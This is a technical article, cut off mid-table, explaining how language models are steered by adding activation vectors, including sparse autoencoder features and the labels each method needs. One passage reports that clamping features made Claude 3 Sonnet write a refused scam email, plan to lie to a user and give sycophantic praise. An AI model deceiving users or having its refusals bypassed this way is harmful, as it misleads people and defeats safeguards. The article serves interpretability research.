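# Steering language models without labelled examples: sparse autoencoder features and unsupervised search for directions

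## Steering directions and the places where labels enter

Steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way from the input text to the next word. The model's weights and the user's prompt stay the same. While the model runs, a researcher adds a fixed vector to the activations at some point inside it, which can make the model answer in German, for example, or make its answers flattering.

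Researchers usually compute a steering vector from texts labelled by whether they show a given behaviour. These examples take effort to collect, and they limit the method to behaviours somebody thought of in advance, so it is poorly suited to finding unexpected ones. Several methods therefore look for directions without labelled examples, and their inventors often call them "unsupervised". These methods use very different amounts of human input, so a claim that one saves labels is hard to assess without knowing which labels it avoids and at what stage.

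### Adding a vector to the residual stream

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and sends them through a stack of layers: 26 in the small open model Gemma-2-2B, 36 in Qwen3-4B. At each token position the model keeps a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. This is the residual stream, an idea that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues introduced in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Leaving out a normalisation step, layer $\ell$ makes two additions at position $i$:

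$$\tilde{h}_i = h_i^{(\ell)} + \text{attn}\big(h_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_i^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde{h}_i + \text{mlp}(\tilde{h}_i).$$

The attention part brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP, a small network, works on one position at a time. Because both steps are additions, a vector that enters the stream at one layer stays in the sum that every later layer reads. Steering exploits this:

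$$h_i^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_i^{(\ell)} + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is a steering vector of length 1 and $\alpha$ is the steering strength; a negative $\alpha$ steers in the opposite direction. Many papers leave $v$ at its original length and report a multiplier instead, so a multiplier of 2 can mean quite different strengths in two papers. Papers also differ in whether they add the vector at one layer or several, and at every token or only at those the model generates.

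These methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a concept a person can name corresponds to a direction in activation space. The hypothesis may be false for any given behaviour.

### From contrast pairs to a vector

A contrast pair is two texts, one that shows a behaviour and one that does not. For positive sentiment, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about being happy today because it is sunny, paired with one about not being happy because it is raining. Another common format is a multiple-choice question, where the two texts share the question and end in different answer letters. The sentences in the weather example differ in weather as well as mood, so a vector from this pair alone would contain some of both. Averaging over many pairs removes such incidental differences, provided they vary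 from pair to pair.

The average is the difference-in-means vector. With $N$ pairs, and with $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ for the activations of the two texts in pair $i$ at some chosen layer and token (often the last),

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right).$$

This equals the mean activation on the examples minus the mean activation on the counterexamples, so the texts do not strictly have to come in pairs. Suppose the residual stream had two coordinates instead of hundreds or thousands, and three contrast pairs gave these activations:

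| Pair | With the behaviour | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 5) | (0, 6) | (2, −1) |
| 3 | (4, 9) | (2, 9) | (2, 0) |

The mean activation is (3, 5) with the behaviour and (1, 5) without it, so the difference-in-means vector is (2, 0). Adding this vector unscaled to a new activation of (1, 4) gives (3, 4). The second coordinate varies widely from pair to pair, as it might if it tracked the topic of the text, but its mean is 5 in both groups, so it cancels in the difference.

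Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that, of all fixed vectors, this average minimises the expected squared distance $\mathbb{E}\,\|h^{+} - h^{-} - v\|^2$ between a shifted negative activation and its positive partner. The theorem concerns distances between activations, and a vector could minimise them while hardly changing the model's text. In their multiple-choice tests on Llama-7B-Chat, a model from 2023, the average also had the best accuracy of four constructions for all seven behaviours. For refusal it reached 90 per cent, against 80 for the weights of a trained classifier and 64 for a principal component of the differences. The ranking is still disputed. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, cites reports on both sides and keeps to the difference in means for lack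 of a clearly better alternative.

### Where a label can enter

Producing a reliable steering vector from a trained model takes four steps, and any of them can use labels.

1. Learning candidate directions. Contrast pairs are labels at this stage, since somebody has to know which text of each pair shows the behaviour.
2. Choosing a candidate for a given behaviour. This includes choosing its layer and its sign, that is, which end of the direction means more of the behaviour.
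3. Setting the strength. Too little does nothing and too much ruins the text, so researchers try several values and score the results.
4. Checking the effect. Somebody, or some program, has to judge whether the steered text shows the behaviour.

Im and Li use labels at all four stages. They start from contrast pairs, pick layer 13 after comparing layers, select a multiplier between 0.5 and 3 on a validation set, and score the outcome on held-out questions, with GPT-4 judging free-form answers. Labels at the later stages are easy to overlook. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) steers models towards low-resource languages with vectors from data unrelated to the test tasks, but it uses validation results to choose the best strength for each layer, task and language. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) sets the sign of every direction, whatever the extraction method,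 by its correlation with the 0 or 1 labels that prompts carry for the concept. Even a direction built without those labels would therefore receive one bit of labelled information at the choosing stage.

A behaviour label is a judgement about whether a particular text shows the behaviour in question. Writing 1 or 0 beside a text labels it, and so does putting texts in a folder because they all show the behaviour, even if nobody marks them individually. A stage of a method is label-free when none of its inputs contains such a judgement, so a method can be label-free at some stages and not at others.

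Web pages collected with no behaviour in mind count as unlabelled text, because nobody has judged which of them show the behaviour. Descriptions written by a language model are a less clear case. Given the texts on which a direction is most active, a model may write "expressions of gratitude", and a user who wants gratitude can then choose that direction without labelling anything. The choice still depends on a judgement, which the model made cheaply and which may be wrong. The same is true of checking the results when a language model grades the steered text in place of a person.

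Choosing prompts is also weak supervision, and it can greatly affect how well steering works. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only the text and token position from which they read activations. They tested three open models from 2024 on 20 targets, such as mentioning cats or answering in emoji. Average success was 0.198 when they averaged activations over the tokens of answers that displayed the behaviour, and 0.476 when they read the last token of a prompt that instructed the model to display it. When they read the last token of both texts, changing the text alone raised average success from 0.216 to 0.476.

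These are the best scores over a grid of layers and strengths. The same judge model's ratings are used both to choose the best setting and to report its score, which inflates the scores in every condition. That inflation is unlikely to explain the gap between conditions. Starting a prompt with "Answer every question in an emoji-heavy style" puts a good deal of information about the target behaviour into the activations, even without labelled answers.

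Lao (2026), in *Position*, makes the same complaint about computer vision. Lao reviewed all 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title from the 2020 to 2025 meetings of CVPR, a leading vision conference, and found that they relied more and more on outside pretrained models. Those models learned from pictures that people had framed, centred and selected. Lao asks authors to state which parts of a pipeline are label-free and which depend on human supervision. Lao argues that if assumptions are unavoidable, there is all the more reason to state them, in reply to the objection that every pipeline involves human choices, which would make the distinction merely verbal.

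For steering, I would draw the boundary at the trained model, because chat models have already learned from human demonstrations and ratings, and no method of steering them is entirely free of human judgement. The four stages include only the labels that somebody adds in order to steer. A person with no labelled examples can also use the stages to see when the work will require some.

### Borderline methods

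Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, learned a separate vector $z$ for each sentence. Starting from a random vector, they used gradient descent to maximise $\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z)$, the log probability of the chosen sentence $x$ under GPT-2, a small model from 2019. With the vector added at layer 6 or 7 of 12, the model reproduced the sentences almost perfectly. The target sentence provides the supervision during learning, so there are no candidate vectors to choose between afterwards.

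The same paper uses sentiment labels both to learn and to check its sentiment transfer, which it describes as "fully unsupervised". It averages the vectors of 100 sentences from each sentiment class and subtracts one average from the other, then checks the result with a classifier trained on sentiment labels. Recent work that optimises a vector towards target text is more explicit about supervision. *SALSA* (2026), on speech models, calls its objective supervised, and *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) builds its vector from 50 question-and-answer pairs that elicit the trait.

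Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues published in 2022, completes each yes-or-no question once with "yes" and once with "no". It then fits a probe that assigns each version a probability of being true, so that the two probabilities sum to one and stay away from one half. The method doesn't require anyone to label the right answers, but someone has to construct the pairs, which is prompt choice at the learning stage. The probe fits equally well if true and false are swapped, so choosing the sign of the direction requires outside information at the choosing stage.

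Principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance, also leaves the sign undetermined, and it depends even more on how the contrast set is built. In the three pairs above, the first principal component of the six activations lies about six degrees from the second axis, which tracked topic. The first principal component of the three differences is exactly that axis, which is at right angles to the difference-in-means vector. Im and Li observed a similar result in a real model's activations for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), where the positive and negative examples varied along a direction nearly orthogonal to the one found by principal component analysis.

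Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, used a model's own output probabilities to sort the texts. They prompted the model to name the gender described in a sentence and computed $s = P(\text{female words}) - P(\text{male words})$. Sentences with $s$ above 0.05 went into one group, those below −0.05 into another, and the rest formed a neutral group. The vector is the difference between the first two groups' mean activations, measured from the neutral mean, with each sentence weighted by its score.

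On eight chat models, the resulting vector correlated with the models' own gender scores at least as strongly as a difference-in-means vector did (0.98 against 0.84 on Llama-3.1-8B). The choice of layer and the main check rely on the same scores, so they don't need human-labelled sentences either. Supervision remains at the learning stage, in the word lists, the prompts about gender and a corpus written to contain gendered language. The same three authors call the method unsupervised in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), although there it still needs a dataset that they assume encodes the concept.

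In a thesis, Akar optimised a string of 20 input tokens, instead of a vector, to follow the prompt and produce activations that match a target. The target is made by adding a difference-in-means vector computed from paired German and English texts, so learning the string still depends on labels indirectly. Akar then recovered a vector by subtracting the activations without the string from those with it. Averaged over 30 prompts, the recovered vector made Gemma-2-2B answer in German 80 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the original vector. Akar also used success rates, measured mainly with a language-detection program, to choose the layers and strength.

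All of these methods need a person to name the behaviour, or at least the concept, before the search for a direction begins, but two other families do not. The first trains a sparse autoencoder, a wide network with one hidden layer that learns from unlabelled text to rebuild the language model's activations from a few active units. The direction that each unit writes is then a candidate for steering. The second, perturbation search, looks for small vectors that, when added at an early layer, cause large changes in the activations at a later one.

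## Sparse autoencoder features as steering directions

A language model has to represent far more concepts than its residual stream has coordinates. Under the superposition hypothesis, it does this by giving concepts directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for many more such directions than dimensions. If only a few concepts are present at any one token, each activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and it should be possible to recover that set from enough activations.

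This is a dictionary learning problem, and a sparse autoencoder solves it approximately. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used one on a one-layer transformer. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to two small open models from the Pythia family, whose residual streams have 512 and 1,024 coordinates.

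### Training on unlabelled activations

Training needs a large body of ordinary text. The researcher runs the language model over it and records the residual stream at one layer, which gives one activation vector $x$ per token (the $h$ of the previous section without its indices). The encoder then computes an activation for every feature:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}).$$

Row $j$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of feature $j$. Its dot product with $x$, plus a bias, gives a raw score, and the function $\sigma$ turns most raw scores into zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation from what is left:

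$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j.$$

The vector $d_j$ is the decoder direction of feature $j$, and the dictionary is the full set of these vectors. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise, on average over tokens,

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z),$$

where $S$ penalises having many active features and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. The formula contains activations and weights but no judgement about any text, so this stage is label-free in the sense of the previous section.

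Autoencoders differ mainly in how they keep $z$ sparse. The early ones use ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, and an L1 penalty, which adds up the feature activations. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder directions to compensate.

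The L1 penalty makes the activations of active features too small, a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose one feature with a direction of length 1 is present in the amount $c$. If the feature is active, the activation $z$ that minimises $(c - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is $z = c - \lambda/2$, which is too small by $\lambda/2$.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a top-k rule, which keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. It drops the penalty because $k$ already fixes the number of active features. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each feature its own threshold $\theta_j$. Its JumpReLU function leaves scores above the threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

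If the raw scores are 3, 0.4 and −1, and the 0.4 is noise, ReLU returns 3, 0.4 and 0, which keeps the noise. Lowering every bias by 0.4 would remove it but would also reduce the 3 to 2.6. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 and top-k with $k = 1$ both return 3, 0 and 0.

JumpReLU autoencoders use an L0 penalty, which counts active features and ignores their size. This makes the thresholds hard to train, because a tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't change the loss on a given token. The average loss over many tokens does change, because a higher threshold switches the feature off wherever its score was only just high enough. On each such token, the penalty falls by $\lambda$ but the reconstruction gets worse. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the net effect from scores in a narrow window around the threshold. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, their reconstructions were at least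 as faithful as those of top-k autoencoders at equal sparsity. Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU.

### Reading with the encoder, writing with the decoder

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats each feature's two directions as separate operations. The encoder direction reads from the residual stream and determines whether the feature is active, and the decoder direction writes into the stream when the feature is active.

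Steering adds a vector to the model's activations, so the decoder direction $d_f$ is the natural choice. If $z_f$ rises by 1 while the other features stay the same, the reconstruction moves by exactly $d_f$. The loss compares weighted sums of decoder directions with real activations, which makes $d_f$ an estimate of what the feature contributes to the stream. The encoder direction only has to produce the right value of $z_f$.

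An example with two coordinates shows how far apart the two can be. Let $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and suppose every activation is an exact mixture of them. The encoder directions that recover both amounts are $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$. The encoder direction for feature 2 is at right angles to $d_1$, so that feature 1 cannot set feature 2 off. Anyone who steered with it would be adding

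$$(0, 1.25) \approx 1.56\,d_2 - 0.94\,d_1,$$

which turns feature 2 up and feature 1 down.

In trained autoencoders, too, features with similar decoder directions have encoder weights offset in a way that prevents crosstalk, according to Anthropic researchers quoted in a forum post by k uhlig. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue more generally for using the decoder because a good detector's weights may reflect more than the signal it detects. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* defines the encoder matrix as the transpose of the decoder matrix, so the two give the same directions.

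### Adding a feature and clamping it

The simpler way to steer with a feature is to add a multiple of its decoder direction, $\alpha\, d_f$, at each token, which doesn't require running the autoencoder alongside the model. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) multiplies the decoder direction by the feature's largest activation during training and by a coefficient, then stores the result.

Strengths are also hard to compare between papers here. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) uses a coefficient of 5 for every feature. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) bases the coefficient on the average length of the residual stream, which was about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. Its main ranges go up to 1,000 for Qwen, 400 for Gemma and 10 for Llama. A strength of 10 is less than 1% of the average length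 in the Qwen model.

Features in the same dictionary also need different steering strengths. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) points out that if the decoder directions of two features have cosine similarity $c$, adding $\alpha$ of one shifts the other by about $\alpha c$. In its example, the model starts to refuse at a much lower strength when steered with a feature surrounded by similar directions than with an isolated feature.

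Clamping sets the feature's activation to a chosen value $a$ and leaves the other features alone. Templeton and colleagues first split the activation into the reconstruction and an error term, $e = x - \hat{x}$, which holds everything the autoencoder failed to rebuild. They change $z_f$ to $a$ in the reconstruction, add the error term back and pass the result to the next layer. Written out, the new activation is

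$$x' = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{j \neq f} z_j d_j + a\,d_f + e.$$

The original activation is the same expression with $z_f$ in place of $a$. Subtracting one from the other leaves a single term:

$$x' = x + (a - z_f)\,d_f.$$

Clamping therefore also adds a multiple of the decoder direction, but the multiple depends on how active the feature already is at that token.

Take $x = (2, 1)$ with the two decoder directions above and zero biases. This time the autoencoder is imperfect, as real ones are, and gives $z = (1.5, 0.5)$. The reconstruction is $1.5\,d_1 + 0.5\,d_2 = (1.8, 0.4)$ and the error term is $(0.2, 0.6)$. Clamping the second feature to 5 adds $4.5\,d_2 = (2.7, 3.6)$ to $x$, which gives $(4.7, 4.6)$. Adding $5\,d_2$ regardless of the current activation would give $(5, 5)$.

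Clamping a feature and adding a constant vector have nearly the same effect at high strengths. A feature is inactive at most tokens, where clamping it to $a$ adds exactly $a\,d_f$. Even where it is active, clamping it to ten times its maximum adds between nine and ten times that maximum, as long as the feature stays within its usual range. The difference matters more when removing a feature. Clamping to zero subtracts the feature wherever it is active and changes nothing elsewhere, which a constant vector cannot do. A steered answer may also drift to the feature's topic during generation, which activates the feature without any intervention. Clamping then adds less, while a constant vector still adds the same amount.

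If the researcher drops the error term, the model receives $(4.5, 4.0)$ in the example instead of $(4.7, 4.6)$. Dropping it changes the activation even when clamping should have no effect. Setting the second feature to 0.5, its current value, would turn $(2, 1)$ into $(1.8, 0.4)$.

Gao and colleagues measured the damage in GPT-4 by replacing its activations at one layer with the reconstructions of an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted the next token about as poorly as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent on an older measure, which compares the damage with that from setting the activations to zero. Setting them to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure. Without the error term, a change in the model's text could therefore come from the damage as easily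 as from the feature.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet experiments

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which brought feature steering to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three autoencoders on activations from the middle layer, using ReLU and an L1 penalty, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. About 2 per cent of the features in the smallest autoencoder, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

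To find a feature for a concept, they usually entered a prompt about it and looked at which features were most active. One prompt was rarely enough to identify the right feature. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features included one for that bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. They often added prompts without the concept and discarded features that were active on those too. Choosing a direction this way involves labelling prompts by whether they contain the concept, though on a very small scale.

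They then clamped the chosen feature at every token and kept the error term. They expressed the clamped value as a multiple of the feature's highest activation on the autoencoder's training data.

| Feature | Clamping value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | The model describes itself as the bridge |
| Scam emails | 10 | It writes a scam email that it otherwise refuses to write |
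| Sycophantic praise | 5 | It calls a user who claims to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" an unmatched genius |
| Secrecy | 5 | It plans on a scratchpad to lie to the user |
| Addition | 5 | It gives 3 as the output of code that multiplies 1 by 2 |
| Internal conflict | 2 | It repeats a word that it otherwise claims to have forgotten at the user's request |
| AI assistant | −2 | It answers "Who are you?" by calling itself a person |

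The most thorough case is a feature for errors in code. It was active on division by zero and on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. Clamping the feature to 3 made the model produce an error message for correct code. Clamping it to −5 made the model give the output that faulty code would have produced without its bug, and with a slightly different prompt the model rewrote the code correctly. Effects in both directions that match what the feature detects are better evidence than a single odd answer, but Templeton and colleagues warn that the rewriting depended on details of the prompt.

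Interesting effects typically required setting a feature outside its normal range, usually to between −10 and 10 times its maximum activation. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, while in ordinary text several related features are active together. At around 100 times the maximum, the model produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

Most published examples are single transcripts for features that the researchers picked, so they show that some features can steer a model but not what share can. Estimating that share requires a random sample. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* draws 300 live features from each dictionary, keeps those with a valid description and uses each to steer the model on three prompts. A language model then judges whether the text has moved towards the described concept.

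Templeton and colleagues write in the Sonnet paper, "We haven't rigorously evaluated our features against other steering methods", but the appendix has a small comparison. They took seven cases in which a feature had steered successfully and one or two examples had been enough to find it. For each case, they computed a difference-in-means vector from the same examples, adding counterexamples where necessary, and tuned its strength by hand. The vector worked about as well as the feature in two cases, gender bias and agreement. In the other five, including secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, only the feature steered usefully.

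The comparison favours the features because it includes only cases where a feature had already worked. The small number of examples also favours them. One or two examples may be enough to pick a direction from an existing list, but a difference in means needs many more to cancel incidental differences. The paper acknowledges that other methods may do as well or better with more examples.

### Many directions, few guarantees

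A trained dictionary supplies many candidate directions. The largest Sonnet dictionary offered about 12 million, even with 65 per cent of its features dead. Templeton and colleagues still thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of all the features in the model, so a user may find no feature for the behaviour they want.

The training loss also does not favour features that steer. It measures how accurate and sparse the reconstruction is at one layer, not how a feature affects later layers or the model's text. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could respond consistently to something and have no function at all. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) separates features that mainly track the input from those that mainly affect the output, and *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) notes that individual features vary widely in how useful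 they are for steering.

Only a few of the active features may be relevant to controlling a model's output language. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) looked for features in Llama 3.1 8B that were active on every one of 100 sentences in a given language. Nearly all of these were also active on every one of 100 strings of random tokens, so they could hardly represent the language. Excluding them typically left fewer than five features per language. The steering vector is the sum of the decoder directions of the strongest remaining features, each weighted by the feature's average activation. In translation tests on three models, these vectors had the best average score of the steering methods compared. The method still uses labels to choose features, since somebody has to group the sentences by language.

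Steering with a badly chosen feature can be worse than not steering at all. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports refusal rates for two models on safe and unsafe prompts. Steering with a feature selected for refusal gave the highest refusal rates on unsafe prompts. Steering with a random feature brought refusals close to zero on both kinds of prompt, below the rate without steering. The paper attributes this drop to general disruption.

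## Whether a feature's description predicts its effect

A public dictionary has too many features to try one by one, so users usually search the feature descriptions, which are short summaries of what each feature responds to. Someone who wants a model to write about weddings looks for a description that mentions weddings and adds that feature's decoder direction. They assume that because the feature is active on texts about weddings, it represents weddings, and that adding its direction will therefore make the model write about them.

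A feature's description may not predict its effect when steering. The description may be wrong about which texts activate the feature. Even an accurate description only covers what the encoder direction detects, while steering adds the decoder direction to the model's activations. The later layers can then alter the effect of that change before it reaches the text.

### Where descriptions come from

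Most feature descriptions come from a language model that has seen the feature's most activating texts, a recipe that *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* credits to Bills and colleagues (2023). The benchmark SAEBench then tests the description, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* explains. A judge model has to predict which of $M$ new texts activate the feature. If $y_m$ is 1 when the feature is active on text $m$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_m$ is the judge's prediction, the score is the share of correct predictions:

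$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m].$$

If a judge is right on 12 of 14 texts, the description scores 0.86. Scoring doesn't involve adding the feature's direction to the model, so the description of a feature with no effect on the output can still get a perfect score.

Descriptions also cover texts that do not activate the feature and miss texts that do, according to earlier evidence cited in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Paulo and colleagues in which such descriptions had a weak negative correlation with features' effects on the output.

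### A month feature that writes years

*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes a feature at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B that is active on the names of months. Adding its decoder direction makes the model write the digits of years.

They found this by measuring the effect of every feature in a dictionary of 16,384. For each one, they generated 896 short texts with its decoder direction added, ran the finished texts back through the model, and recorded the average activation of all the features. Subtracting the averages for unsteered text gives a list of effects:

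$$y = \mathbb{E}_{\text{steered}}[z] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsteered}}[z].$$

For the month feature, the ten features that increased most included those for the number two, the space before a number, the last digit of a year and the third digit of a year such as 2015. The month feature itself was not among the ten. The measure is noisy, since the feature that increased most by far is active on 45 per cent of tokens and has no clear pattern.

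The feature turned out to be active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", which suggests why adding it makes the model write years. A language model picks each token from the residual stream at the previous position, so it chooses "January" at "of", where the feature is inactive. The feature becomes active one position later, at "January", when a year is likely to come next. Adding its decoder direction at the end of an unrelated sentence puts the model in roughly the same state, and it continues with a year. Making the model write "January" would require a direction that is present at "of".

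Chalnev and colleagues did not test this mechanism, and they say they picked the example by hand. But a second feature, which is active on the word "say" and increases a feature for "Hello", also fits the pattern. Their wedding feature behaves as its description suggests, because a word about weddings is usually followed by more text about weddings. Descriptions may therefore be more reliable for topics, which last for many tokens, than for words in fixed sequences.

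### Input scores and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov look for a way to identify such mismatches in bulk. They replace the description with a list of tokens from the logit lens. This technique takes a vector from an earlier layer and applies the model's final step, which normally turns the last layer's activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Applied to a decoder direction, it shows which tokens the direction would promote if the layers in between did nothing. They keep the top 20 tokens, here called $L_f$.

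The input score measures whether the feature is active on those same tokens. From up to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature, they take the most activating token in each. If $T$ is the collection of these tokens,

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L_f\}|}{|T|}.$$

The output score measures whether steering actually promotes the tokens. They run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature. Of the 20 tokens, they take the one that the model now ranks highest, with probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens. Then

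$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

The rank hardly affects the output score in practice. At most 100 tokens can have a probability of 1 per cent or more, so any token with that probability ranks in the top 100 of about 256,000, and the bracket is at least 0.999. An output score of 0.01 therefore means that steering gives one of the 20 tokens a probability of about 1 per cent. Neither score requires a behaviour label, and computing the output score takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics processor.

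Among 100 random features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in all, those in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and in the layers between them, both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

Steering was measured by how many of the 20 tokens appeared in continuations of 50 neutral sentence openings. Continuations contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of these tokens across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score above 0.9. Random subsets of the same size did no better than the full set. Choosing late layers explains only part of the gain, since late-layer features averaged about 0.8 before any filtering. The test is partly circular, because the same 20 tokens define both the output score and steering success.

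A better test uses AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model rates steered text from 0 to 2 for the described concept, instruction following and fluency. On the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, discarding features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average rating from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These are 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold gains over the paper's own unfiltered run. The abstract reports a "2–3x" improvement because it compares the filtered features with the lower scores that AxBench originally reported. The higher averages cover only the features that were kept, so filtering does not help someone whose concept belongs to a discarded feature.

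The filter can also accept a feature with the wrong effect. One feature at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B is active on "contact" and has an output score of 0.215, well above the threshold. Steering with it makes the model repeat "lenses", and the score is high because "lenses" is also on the feature's list. Features for "long" and "mission" similarly produced "term" and "statement". Across the sample, features with input scores of at least 0.1 tended to promote words that often occur next to their top token, whatever their output score. A high output score and a low input score together are therefore a safer guide than a high output score alone.

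A feature with a low output score can also have an effect. One feature at layer 8 is active on "primary" and has an output score of 0.000005, yet at high strength it makes the model repeat "school". Its score is close to zero presumably because "school" is not among its 20 tokens. At medium strength, one continuation was about a teacher, which the paper counts as no effect, though it could be chance.

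### Better descriptions and better steering

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* compares whole sparse autoencoders instead of single features. Wang and colleagues trained 90 of them, covering three open models, five architectures and six levels of sparsity. For each autoencoder, they averaged the description scores of 1,000 features and, separately, the AxBench ratings of 100 features sampled from those.

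Kendall's rank coefficient measures how well the ranking of dictionaries by description quality agrees with their ranking by steering performance. It is the share of pairs in which the dictionary with better descriptions also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse. The coefficient was 0.298, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agree on about 65 per cent of pairs. Agreement was strongest, at 0.54, among dictionaries with about 50 active features per token, and was indistinguishable from zero among those with 520 or 820.

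The coefficient is little help in choosing between two features in the same dictionary. A dictionary with better descriptions on average may also have other advantages, and the coefficient doesn't show whether its best-described features are the ones that steer the model.

The same paper proposes another way to choose features, based on how much each one changes the model's confidence. For the $k$ most likely next tokens, it computes

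$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

with and without the feature amplified, then keeps the features with the largest change in either direction. The method ignores which tokens become more likely.

| AxBench rating (0 to 2) | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selection by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
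| Selection by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The averages in the table amount to gains of 41, 37 and 13 per cent over the output score, all below the 52.52 per cent the paper reports. Wang and colleagues also tried several groups of features for each dictionary and kept the group that steered best, which inflates the result.

Even so, selecting features by the strength of their effects, without considering their meaning, raises a rating that depends on the described concept. This suggests that many features fail because they barely affect the output, and that descriptions are a better guide for those that do affect it. If descriptions were usually wrong about effects, this selection would mostly produce strong effects that don't match the descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen, who label features from tagged forum posts, likewise call their selected features "surprisingly causal"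 of their labels, even when they choose them only by what activates them.

The abstract makes the stronger claim that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes among the most effective features. The coefficient behind this claim, −0.069, measures how description scores relate to the percentage gain from selection. A dictionary that steers badly before selection can more easily show a large percentage gain, so the coefficient is weak evidence about how well the selected features steer.

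### The same feature at different strengths

Researchers often check a description by adding the feature at one typical strength and reading the model's output. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) treat this test as one cell in a grid. The columns are steering strengths, and the rows are the single feature, several features together, and random directions that distort the residual stream by a similar amount.

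Their main example is a feature in Qwen3-1.7B. They described it as an AI self-disclaimer because it was most active on sentences in which the model denies having thoughts or emotions. They steered the model with this feature at five strengths and asked it questions about its identity. For comparison, they tested a feature described as humans creating art. They counted how often the answers used words such as "consciousness" and "meaning".

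| Share of answers at each strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
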